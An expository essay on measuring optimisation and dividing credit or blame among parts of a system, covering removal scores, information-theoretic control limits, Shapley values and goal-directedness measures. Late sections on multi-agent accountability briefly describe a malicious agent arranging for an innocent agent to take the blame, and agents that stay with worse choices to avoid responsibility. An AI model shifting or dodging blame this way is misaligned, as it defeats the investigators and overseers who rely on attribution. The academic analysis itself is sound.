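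A part's score also depends on when the result is measured. Suppose a locksmith is coming in the morning and will open the lock if it is still shut. The person at the third dial makes a difference of 7.875 bits if we measure the result at midnight, but 0 bits if we measure it at noon, because the lock would have been open by then anyway. A result may also keep improving for as long as the agent acts, so that there is no natural time to measure it. Anyone who uses a reference agent has to choose a time of measurement as well as a starting state for both agents.

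### Changing one region at a time

The Dovetail group's *Optimizer* page turns the same idea into a locality test, which is a way to find an optimiser rather than score one already found. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and the system optimises from one state but not the other, that is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to that region. The page adds that the region may stop being an optimiser if we move it or change its surroundings, and that the amount of change it can tolerate could serve as a measure of its robustness.

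Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, shows how the test might work. In it, a pattern called a glider gun sends out a stream of small moving shapes called gliders. One could flip a single cell, run the grid for a thousand steps, count the gliders, and repeat this for every other cell. The cells whose change stops the stream would show where the gun is. In some other systems, the test would find no such place. It would not locate evolution in one region of the earth, because living things would return to any square mile that somebody cleared.

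The search can wrongly count cells outside an optimiser as part of it. Flipping some blank cells far from the gun might create a moving pattern that hits the gun and destroys it. The blank cells would then pass the test, although nobody would call them part of the gun. Changing only one cell at a time makes such accidents rare, but it also makes redundancy harder to detect. Changing one thermostat at a time never cools the room, so the search would miss both thermostats. Changing larger groups of cells would reveal redundant parts, but it would also cause more of these accidents.

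A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* parodies this approach by defining an atom as the smallest section of the world that, when replaced with random noise, makes it certain that no atom is happening. The commenter doubts that anyone could develop an atomic theory from that definition. The reply is that Yudkowsky's score was never meant as a definition. It measures how much optimisation there is, as length measures how big an object is, and nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. This is a fair defence of the score, but a search for optimisers does need a definition, because the searcher has to be able to tell whether the optimisation has stopped.

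The bottle cap illustrates this dependence. The companion page, *Defining optimization*, lists it as a difficult case because adding a cap is a tiny change that greatly restricts where the water can go. According to the page, neither the cap nor a capped bottle sitting still is optimising. If so, the cap fails the locality test, as it should, because taking it off stops no optimisation. The liver still passes, because removing it stops the optimising system that Flint sees in a man and his economy.

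The *Optimizer* page doubts that the test is sufficient, because one could construct a system in which changing any single part leads to optimisation but changing any larger collection of parts does not. An example is a heater with two switches, wired like the light switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. If the heater is off, flipping either switch turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off. Each switch therefore passes the test alone, but the pair fails. The page compares this to synergistic information, which two sources carry jointly and neither carries alone. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the position of one gives no information about whether the heater is on, but the two positions together determine it. If heating the room is worth 3 bits and flipping a switch counts as acting, each switch has a stand-alone score of 3 and a removal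 score of −3, and the pair has a net score of 0.

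## Separating a controller's share from its environment's

A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a score for getting one can reflect the surroundings more than the person. The same commenter also gives the example of a bottle of water, which is trivial to pick up from a table and vastly harder to assemble from scattered molecules. A removal score does not separate the two contributions, because without the person nobody buys the taco, however much the city contributed.

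A controller is a device, such as a thermostat, that acts on a system to steer its state. To separate its share from its environment's, we can ask how much a controller could achieve in the same surroundings without observing them. Doing better than that takes information. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a limit on how much better a controller can do with information, measuring success by how much less uncertain the state becomes.

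### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a system is the uncertainty about its state, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) × log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that is certain to show heads has 0 bits, and the three dials of the lock, each at a random position, have 9 bits. A controller removes entropy if the state is less uncertain after the controller acts than before.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the variables are the initial state X and the controller's action C:

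I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X given C)

If the controller does the same thing whatever the state, we learn nothing about the state from its action, and the mutual information is 0. If we can work out the state exactly from the action, the mutual information equals H(X).

Engineers call control without sensing "open-loop" and control with sensing "closed-loop". Earplugs are open-loop, since they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones are closed-loop, because they pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse. Touchette and Lloyd's limit relates the two:

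entropy removed ≤ the most that control without sensing could remove + I(X;C)

Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to what the controller can remove. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Take all the occasions on which the controller chose one particular action. On those occasions it did what a controller without a sensor could have done, but it started from a narrower range of states. It therefore removed no more entropy than the best controller without a sensor could remove from some starting distribution.
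2. Average over all the actions. Before the controller acted, the uncertainty that remained for someone who knew its choice was H(X) − I(X;C). Afterwards, that person's uncertainty is at least this amount minus the most that control without sensing could remove.
3. Someone who does not know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the final state. Rearranging the terms gives the limit.

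### A coin that the controller may flip

In the simplest case, the state is a fair coin, and the controller may turn it over or leave it alone. A controller that cannot see the coin removes 0 bits of entropy, because a fair coin is still equally likely to show either side after being turned over. It also removes 0 bits from a biased coin, because turning the coin over only swaps the two probabilities. The first term of the limit is therefore 0, and any reduction in entropy depends on the sensor.

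With a perfect sensor, the controller can turn the coin over whenever it shows tails. The coin then always ends up heads, and the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the coin ends up heads nine times in ten. A coin with those odds has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplied.

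The table adds a sensor that is always wrong. The last column shows the net score for someone who prefers heads, where heads scores 1 bit and tails 0.

| Sensor | Information (bits) | Chance of heads at the end | Entropy removed (bits) | Net score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 9/10 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

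A sensor that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. A controller that treats the wrong sensor's readings as correct still removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the coin, but the coin always ends up tails.

### Surroundings that help and surroundings that resist

The first term of the limit comes closest to measuring what the surroundings contribute. Suppose that a machine can be in any of 32 states and always returns to the same one, whatever anyone does. It loses 5 bits of entropy, and a controller attached to it deserves no credit. If the machine instead returns to that state only when someone presses a reset button, a controller can press the button without observing the machine's state, so the 5 bits still belong to the first term. This seems to give the controller too little credit for pressing the right button, because the limit counts information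 about the machine's current state but not knowledge of what its buttons do.

The first term can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic motion by replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x) at each step. The controller can only make small changes to r. With r near 3.78, a narrow range of possible values becomes about one and a half times as wide at every step. This adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty, so the controller must gather at least 0.59 bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. A controller that did only this would seem to achieve nothing if it were judged by the change in entropy. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller never beat the limit. It came close with a sensor that rounded its readings, but fell clearly short with one whose errors followed a bell curve.

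The first term is the most that control without sensing can remove from any starting distribution, and the controller may have started from a different one. Subtracting this term from what the controller removed therefore may not give the controller's share. For example, imagine a dial with eight positions. If the controller names the dial's current position correctly, the dial moves to position 1. Otherwise, it spins to one of the other seven positions at random. The dial is equally likely to start at either of two positions, so its initial entropy is 1 bit.

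A controller that can see the dial gains 1 bit of information and removes all the entropy. One that cannot see it guesses wrongly half the time, and the entropy rises to 2.4 bits. From the same start, 1 bit of information therefore makes a difference of 2.4 bits. The limit still holds because there are other starting distributions from which a controller without a sensor would not raise the entropy. If somebody always leaves the dial at position 5, for example, the controller can name 5 every time. This makes the first term 0 and the limit 0 + 1 = 1 bit. But 0 is a poor estimate of what the surroundings would have done from the original starting distribution.

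### What the limit leaves out

The limit is the most entropy that a controller could remove with its information, and many controllers remove less. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1 has 4 bits of information. A player who sees no digits can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, even with the most favourable starting distribution, so the limit for the player who sees four is 4 + 1 = 5 bits. That player removes 2.17 bits. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each removes none.

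Waste of this kind may be easy to correct. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far a quantity is from its target and shifts it by the measured distance. If the measurement errors are as large as the variation in the quantity, this achieves nothing, because it replaces the original variation with equally large errors. Shifting the quantity by half the measured distance removes 0.5 bits, the most that the information allows. The sensor and the surroundings are the same in both cases, so the whole difference is due to how well the controller uses its reading, which a division into surroundings and information does not count separately.

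The other omission is preference, as the always-wrong sensor showed. Suppose each of three people at the lock sees one dial and can turn it by any number of clicks. Turning a dial without looking leaves it as random as before, so the first term is 0. Each person gains 3 bits by looking and removes 3 bits by turning the dial to the position they have in mind. The three contributions add up to 9 bits, without the double counting that makes the dials' removal scores sum to 23.6. But the number of bits removed doesn't measure how likely the lock is to open. Two people with the correct positions remove 6 of the 9 bits, although the lock then opens only one time in eight. Someone who has misremembered the correct position also removes 3 bits, but the lock stays shut.

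Touchette and Lloyd recognise that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. Replacing entropy with expected utility is one way to try to account for preferences. A limit of the same form then holds, but it is useless because its first term combines the best starting state with the best fixed action, and no sensor could improve on that combination. For a computer with a password, the first term would describe someone typing a fixed string into a machine that happens to have that string as its password.

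Other researchers have found more useful limits for costs. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) compares a controller with a reference case where the sensor's readings are unrelated to the state, and uses the controller's information to derive a limit on how much the controller can reduce the cost. The reference case keeps the controller and its surroundings, so it isolates the value of sensing better than removing the controller would.

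Even so, a small amount of information can have a very large effect on the outcome. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only for someone who supplies a 50-bit password. A person who guesses the password can expect to get about a billionth of a bit through, while a person who knows it can send the whole million. It would be strange to credit all of this to the 50 bits, because they have this effect only if somebody has built the channel and the person knows what it is and how to use it.

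### Letting a region react or holding it still

A different approach measures how strongly part of a system counteracts a disturbance. It uses a causal network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. We choose an earlier variable x, a later variable y and a region A of the network. We then change x very slightly and compare how much y changes when A may react and when A stays fixed:

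Op(A; x, y) = −log₂ |(dy/dx when A may react) / (dy/dx when A stays fixed)|

Suppose a draught cools a room by 1 degree. If the heater did not react, the room would still be 0.8 degrees colder an hour later than it would have been without the draught. Because the heater reacts, the difference is only 0.1 degrees. The ratio of the second difference to the first is 1/8, so the heater scores 3 bits. A region that does not affect the disturbance scores 0, and one that amplifies it scores below 0.

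"Fixed" means that the heater goes on giving out exactly as much heat as it would have without the draught, not that it is switched off. This avoids having to imagine the world without the heater or choose a reference agent to replace it. It also deals with the bottle cap, which would score about 0 because it prevents a spill but hardly reacts to anything the water does. The liver, however, does react to toxins, so it would still get a positive score for protecting its owner's income from them.

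This measure also depends on information. If nothing in region A depends on x, A cannot react to a change in x and scores 0. The reaction must also be strong enough to matter, so the score combines what A can detect with what it can do, which Touchette and Lloyd's limit keeps separate.

In one model, a thermostat keeps a room at 25 degrees. When the room is more than 1 degree off, the thermostat heats or cools it at full power, which changes the room's temperature by 1 degree per unit of time. Between 24 and 26 degrees, the thermostat uses less power the closer the room is to 25.

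When the room is very cold, the heater scores 0 on this measure even though it is running at full power. At 10 degrees, a draught that makes the room slightly colder does not change the heater's output, so the score is 0. The score becomes positive only once the room gets within 1 degree of the target.

We can repair this by considering many starting temperatures together. For each one between 5 and 45 degrees, we take 1 minus the ratio in the formula after ten units of time, then integrate over that range. In a simulation, the total was 19.96 at full power and 9.98 at half power. The total is roughly the number of degrees of variation that the thermostat removes. At full power, a room that starts at 5 degrees reaches 15 and one that starts at 45 falls to 35, so a range of 40 degrees shrinks to 20. At half power, it shrinks only to 30. Halving the width of the band around the target changes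 the full-power total only slightly, to 19.61.

### Where the measure breaks down

The Lorenz system is a set of three linked equations, first used as a simplified model of atmospheric convection. With one choice of settings, its variables a, b and c all settle at 0. If we treat a as the region and change b slightly at the start, the later differences in b and c are larger when a can react than when it stays fixed. So a has a negative score, even though the whole system is heading for a stable state.

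The negative score may be a merit, although it looks like a failure if we expect every part of a converging system to contribute to the convergence. The system as a whole meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, and the score shows that this part slows the convergence. Flint's definition could not show that, because it does not apply to parts.

Changing c at the start causes a clearer problem. For a short time, the change raises c in one case and lowers it in the other, so the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm. Taking the absolute value, as in the formula above, avoids this, but it treats a heater that leaves the room 0.1 degrees too cold the same as one that overshoots by 0.1 degrees.

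With other settings the Lorenz system is chaotic, and tiny changes grow until they affect everything. The scores then fluctuate wildly and tend to become negative. Over short simulations, making the initial change ten times smaller gives much the same scores, so they are not just noise. The effect credited to *a* also stays within bounds if the comparison holds *a* fixed only for the first ten units of time and lets it react afterwards. But the scores change too much from moment to moment to be a good basis for assigning credit.

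The measure also ignores preferences, just as entropy does. A thermostat mistakenly set to 5 degrees counteracts draughts just as well as one set to 25. The choice of the later variable y can matter even more, as the Watt governor shows. Its two weights swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that people misdescribe the governor when they say it keeps the engine's speed constant. The speed still depends slightly on the workload, and the governor also matches the steam supply to changing demand.

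If x is the workload and y is the engine's speed, the governor has a positive score because it dampens the change in speed. If y is the steam supply, it doesn't change while we hold the governor fixed, so the formula divides by zero. As the response with the governor held fixed shrinks towards zero, the score falls without limit, even though the governor is doing its job. Weinberger also warns that intervening to fix the engine's speed would prevent the governor from performing its function. The region we hold fixed should therefore include the controller but exclude whatever it regulates.

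### Moving the sensor

Both methods need a line between the controller and its environment, and a sensor could go on either side of it. Suppose the sensor in the coin example, which is wrong 10% of the time, is a lamp on the table that lights up when it detects tails, and the controller is only an arm that turns the coin over when the lamp is lit. The arm's action still shares 0.53 bits of information with the coin, so Touchette and Lloyd's limit does not change. Touchette and Lloyd start with a separate sensor and actuator (the part that acts) and then merge them into one controller, which they say amounts to assuming a perfect connection between the two. The information gathered by the lamp therefore counts as the controller's.

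If the arm belongs to the table as well, the controller only decides whether to switch the table on, which it can do without seeing the coin. Control without sensing can now remove up to 0.53 bits instead of 0, and the controller's information falls from 0.53 bits to 0. The coin behaves exactly as before, but the 0.53 bits are now counted in the term for the surroundings instead of the information term.

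The causal measure, by contrast, gives each link in a chain full credit, as removal scores do. If a thermometer affects a room only through one heater, holding either one fixed blocks the whole reaction. The thermometer, the heater and the pair therefore all get the same score, and counting the thermometer as part of the environment doesn't change the heater's score.

This changes if the thermometer also controls a fan. Suppose a sunny window warms the room by 1 degree, the cooling system removes half a degree of this, and the fan removes a quarter, leaving a final difference of a quarter of a degree. If the controller consists of the thermometer and the cooling system, holding it fixed also stops the fan from reacting, and the full degree remains. The ratio is 1/4, and the controller scores 2 bits. If we instead count the thermometer as part of the environment, without changing anything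 in the room, the fan still reacts while we hold the cooling system fixed, and only three quarters of a degree remain. The ratio is then 1/3, and the controller's score drops to 1.58 bits.

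## The view that the whole's score should be divided among the parts

Removal scores help someone decide which dial to guard, but three people could not use them to divide a prize for opening the lock, because their shares would add up to far more than the prize. If they used stand-alone scores instead, nearly all of the prize would go unclaimed.

We can instead start with the total score and divide it among the parts. The lock opened once, so the parts' scores should sum to the score for one opened lock. This requirement, called completeness, still permits many divisions, including one that gives a single dial the whole score. Supporters of this view therefore add a few more requirements, and mathematicians have proved that only one rule meets them all. Anyone who rejects the resulting shares then has to say which requirement is wrong.

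### A table of scores and an average over orders

The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how they might divide the gains. A cooperative game is a table that gives a score for every possible set of parts, with 0 for the empty set. For optimisation, the entry v(S) is the net score of the set S, with all the other parts at their defaults. The table for the lock has eight entries: 0 for the empty set, 0.123 bits for each single dial, 1.107 bits for each pair and 8.982 bits for all three dials.

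The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

share(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial: 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, which is the number of orders in which one can switch on three parts. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the members of S, and no other parts, come before i. The second is what i adds when it joins them. So we can find a part's share by switching the parts on one at a time, noting how much the score rises when this part comes on, and averaging over every order.

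Each dial comes first, second and last equally often, and adds 0.123 bits when it comes first, 0.984 when second and 7.875 when last. Its share is the average, 2.99 bits. In the room with two thermostats, whichever comes on first adds 3 bits and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5 bits. If one person turns two dials and a friend turns the third, the person gets 4.98 bits and the friend gets 4.00.

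The rule can also divide the score when synergy and redundancy mix. For example, Ann and Ben can each set the first two dials, but only Carl can set the third. The table shows how many bits each person adds in each of the six orders.

| Order | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carl | 1.107 | 0 | 7.875 |
| Ann, Carl, Ben | 1.107 | 0 | 7.875 |
| Ben, Ann, Carl | 0 | 1.107 | 7.875 |
| Ben, Carl, Ann | 0 | 1.107 | 7.875 |
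| Carl, Ann, Ben | 8.859 | 0 | 0.123 |
| Carl, Ben, Ann | 0 | 8.859 | 0.123 |
| Average | 1.85 | 1.85 | 5.29 |

Removal scores gave Ann and Ben nothing, and stand-alone scores put Carl last. Dividing the whole's score gives Carl the most because nobody can replace him, but Ann and Ben still get something for work that one of them had to do.

### The four requirements

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original requirements in a slightly different arrangement. In the usual modern form there are four:

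- Completeness: the shares sum to the net score of all the parts together.
- Equal treatment: two parts get the same share if swapping one for the other never changes the score of any set. The three dials must tie, even if one of them is stiff and hard to turn.
- Nothing for idle parts: a part that adds nothing to any set gets 0. A fourth dial that connects to nothing gets no share, however carefully somebody sets it.
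- Additivity: if we add two tables together entry by entry, each part's share of the combined table is the sum of its shares of the two. A firm can score an engineer on two products separately and add the results.

These allow only one division, which we can show by breaking the lock's table into simpler tables. Each dial produces 0.123 bits alone. Each pair produces 0.861 bits beyond what its two members produce separately. All three dials together produce 6.029 bits beyond all of that. In the table for the first two dials, the third dial adds nothing and so gets nothing. The other two are interchangeable, so they must split the 0.861 bits equally. By the same reasoning, the three dials split the 6.029 bits equally. Additivity lets us sum a dial's shares across the tables, so each dial gets 0.123, plus half of 0.861 from each of its two pairs, plus a third of 6.029, which comes to 2.99 again.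 Any table can be broken up in this way, although some of the amounts may be negative. The thermostats produce 3 bits each alone, and the amount for the pair is −3, so each gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

People doubt additivity more than any other requirement, and optimisation scores give them a particular reason to. Suppose two people each open a box with one eight-position dial. If we score the boxes separately and add the results, one open box is worth 3 bits and two are worth 6, and each person's share is 2.625 bits. If we treat the boxes as one task and rank outcomes by how many are open, two open boxes are still worth 6 bits, but exactly one is worth only 2.09, because at least one box opens by chance 15 times in 64. Each person's share is then 2.72 bits. We can use additivity to combine tables once we have decided to add them, but not to decide whether two achievements are separate tasks.

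Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces additivity and the requirement about idle parts with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if a part adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies this condition together with completeness and equal treatment.

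Someone who owns one lock might also ask why they should accept requirements about other games. Neyman (1989) proves in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the original requirements need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the owner's own table and its subgames. A subgame is the same table with some parts left out.

### Sharing blame among agents who act over time

The lock example involves only one move, but most teams make a long series of decisions that affect one another. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents who act over many steps and share one reward. It divides up a failure, measured as the gap between the reward the agents can expect and the most they could have expected together. In its table, the entry for a set of agents is how much the reward would rise if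 those agents switched to the best behaviour available to them and the others didn't change. The default is therefore the agents' actual behaviour, and an agent is "switched on" when it does what it should have done.

They consider several requirements beyond Shapley's. One is that no group should get more blame than the improvement it could have made on its own. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement. In the lock example, if all three people leave their dials untouched, it gives each of them 2.99 bits of blame, though each could have gained only 0.123 bits by acting alone. Another requirement, performance monotonicity, is that an agent's blame should not increase when it changes its behaviour in a way that leaves the result at least as good.

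That last requirement is incompatible with completeness, equal treatment and giving idle agents nothing. A small example proves this. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0. They earn 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other pair of choices earns 0.9.

1. Suppose both choose 0. They fall 2 short of the best result, and either could have closed the gap alone by choosing 2. They are interchangeable, so each gets a blame of 1.
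2. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead, which raises the reward from 0 to 0.9. The second agent can no longer improve anything, because every choice it could make still earns 0.9. It is idle and gets no blame.
3. The first agent could still have earned 2 by choosing 2, so it must take the whole remaining gap of 1.1.

The first agent did better, but its blame rose from 1 to 1.1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. If such an agent knew how it would be scored, it could have a reason to stay with the worse choice.

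Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each set of agents, it takes the improvement the set could have made and divides it equally among the members who ever make a difference. It then averages these shares over all the sets. In the example, the first agent's blame correctly falls from 1 to 0.73 when that agent does better, but the method then leaves 0.37 of the gap unassigned.

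The table shows the results, in bits, for the lock and the thermostats under the rules they compare. They also consider the Banzhaf index, which averages what a part adds over all sets of the other parts, weighted equally, instead of over all orders.

| Rule | One dial | Three dials together | Two thermostats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each could do alone | 0.12 | 0.37 | 6 |
| The most that no group could call excessive | 0.12 | 0.37 | 3 |
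| Average participation | 0.60 | 1.81 | 3 |
| Banzhaf index | 2.49 | 7.48 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.99 | 8.98 | 3 |

Their simulations show the same pattern. In one, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level. They earn a point at each step if enough of them choose the lower level, and lose a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. When one agent choosing the lower level would have been enough, blaming each agent for what it could have changed alone assigns four times the gap between the group's score and the best possible score. When at least two were needed, that rule assigns no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigns more than the gap. The Shapley value assigns exactly the gap in every version, while average participation assigns less as the task requires more coordination.

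A second simulation tested performance monotonicity. One agent steers a figure across an eight-by-eight grid in which some squares carry penalties, and a second agent can override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent plans using a guess about how often the first will follow the best policy instead of a flawed one. The true figure was 40%, and the researchers varied the guess. A rule that rewards good performance should give the second agent the least blame when its guess is right. This happened under average participation but not under the Shapley value. The researchers conclude that there is "no single best choice" of rule.

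### Tracing one action through agents and environment

Members of the same group later studied how the effect of a single action spreads. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. In one case the treatment failed, but it would have had an estimated 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

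The override would have changed both the patient's condition and what the clinician and the AI did afterwards. The researchers isolate the effect of those later decisions by rerunning the case with the original treatment at step 10 but with all the later decisions that would have followed the override. This raises the chance of success by 0.374, which is 45.6% of the override's total effect. The other 54.4% comes through the change in the patient's condition.

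The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI, and most of it goes to the AI. Across 600 failed treatments, they found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the effect through the clinician alone and the effect through the AI alone differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, which shows the need for a rule such as the Shapley value, whose shares must sum to the joint effect. The shares also change sensibly with the simulated clinician's trust in the AI. The more the clinician trusts it, the smaller the clinician's share, which falls to zero for one who never overrides the AI.

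On the patient's side, the researchers divide the effect among the patient's successive states. A state gets a larger share if knowing what would have happened there would remove more of the uncertainty about the effect. Because the states have a fixed order in time, there is no need to average over different orders. In the example, the state at step 13 mattered far more than the earlier ones.

### What has to be settled before the division

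The Shapley value can be calculated only after someone has listed the parts. The person with two dials gets 4.98 bits if listed as one part, but the two dials get 5.99 bits in total if listed separately. People could therefore gain or lose depending on how they describe themselves. A defender can reply that the purpose of dividing the score often determines what to list as parts. For example, if the purpose is to award a prize to people, the parts are people. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, takes account of how the parts are grouped, but someone still has to supply the groups.

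Another response is to give up completeness. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for investigating accidents caused by groups of AI agents and machines. The system gives each agent a degree of responsibility similar to Chockler and Halpern's, so the degrees need not sum to 1. An agent's degree is the highest that any of its messages earns, so sending ten short messages instead of one long one makes no difference. This suits an investigator who wants to know how closely each agent was involved, but an insurer dividing one bill would need another rule.

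Every part also needs a default, and changing one default changes every part's share. Suppose that the third dial, left to itself, would be right half the time instead of one time in eight, and we still count an open lock as 9 bits. The third dial's share falls from 2.99 to 1.71 bits and the other two rise to 3.61 each, although all three people do what they did before. Removal scores depend on defaults too, but a part's removal score depends only on that part's default, while its Shapley value depends on the defaults of all the parts.

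The choice of default can even leave a planner with no share. In another simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model acts as the planner and instructs two actors that carry objects around a grid. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point. The actor got the agents' whole share and the planner got 0, because the method fixes the actor's moves directly, whatever the planner told it. If the default had let the actor follow the planner's old instruction, the planner might well have earned a share.

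Many entries in the table describe combinations that never occur. If we divide a man's income among ten organs, one order in ten starts with a liver working in a body where nothing else does. The sepsis calculation includes a less extreme case, a patient who gets the original treatment at step 10 and then later treatments chosen for someone who got a different one. No such patient appears in the records, so the numbers must come from a model, and several models can fit the same records but give different predictions of what would have happened. The researchers add an assumption that picks out one answer, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

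One reply is to average only over orders that could happen. If a cover hides the third dial until the other two are right, that dial always comes last. The person at the third dial then gets 7.875 bits, which is their full removal score, and the others get 0.55 each. The restriction changes the shares a lot, though they still sum to 8.98. The other reply is that a simulation can run any combination. The full table for thirty parts has more than a billion entries, but sampling some of the orders gives a good estimate. One might try to score the neurons of a network this way.

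Finally, a fair share does not show that a part is pursuing anything. A drop of glue that holds the third dial in the right position gets 2.99 bits, just as a person would. More than half of the effect in the sepsis case goes to the patient's condition, which has no aims. A share of 0 also does not show that a part is idle. In the heater with two switches, each switch adds 3 bits if it comes first and removes 3 bits if it comes second, so both get 0.

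Defenders can accept all this, because the rule was meant to divide a result, and they can use other methods to interpret the shares. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining their shares with a judgement of what each agent could have foreseen. If the clinician could predict the patient's response but not the AI's, the clinician would take 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10 instead of all of it.

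Du and Chen show that, without a further judgement of this kind, an innocent agent can be blamed for harm. A malicious agent can adopt a policy of issuing a harmful command only if it has received a message from a particular innocent agent. The accident would then not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent's degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley value would divide the harm equally between the two agents. Du and Chen therefore call an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty recorded beforehand, which cannot be determined from the scores.

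## The view that credit follows the goal that best explains a part

A drop of glue that holds the third dial in place gets the same removal score and the same Shapley value as a person who knows the combination, yet only the person is trying to open the lock. Some researchers think a score should reflect this difference. They count a part as an optimiser to the extent that ascribing a goal to it predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description does.

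The view starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what we know of its construction. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we may ascribe goals to anything if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

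*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without looking ahead. To describe this network as a mechanism, we would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but it takes only a few words to say that it wants to win.

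### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Each class contains many hypotheses, and the probability that a class gives to some behaviour is a weighted average over its members. If we start by thinking the two classes equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

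P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 250 million times as probable under the device hypotheses as under the agent hypotheses. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses. The agent hypotheses were still favoured, by a factor of nearly 100,000, when a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When another triangle changed its target halfway, the device hypotheses predicted its path better than agent hypotheses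 with one fixed goal, but agent hypotheses that allowed the goal to change predicted it far better than the device hypotheses did. Whether that triangle was classed as an agent therefore depended on which agent hypotheses the researchers had included.

These factors measure evidence for a goal, not achievement. The direct route to a balloon provides about 10 bits of evidence and the wandering route about 17, because the wandering route was longer and its balloon was harder to reach, but the triangle should not get more credit for taking a detour.

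### A score for a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with devices. For a part that chooses among n options, their score in bits is

goal score = average of log₂ P(the actual choice, as predicted from the goal) − log₂(1/n)

The prediction should allow for an imperfect part, so for each level of success the part could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random behaviour that achieves it. When there is only one choice, this gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. A β of 0 means choosing at random, and a very large β means nearly always choosing the best option. They use the level of competence that best predicts what the part does. If the part makes several choices, they add up the terms for each one. If the goal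 is unknown, they take the highest score from a set of candidate goals.

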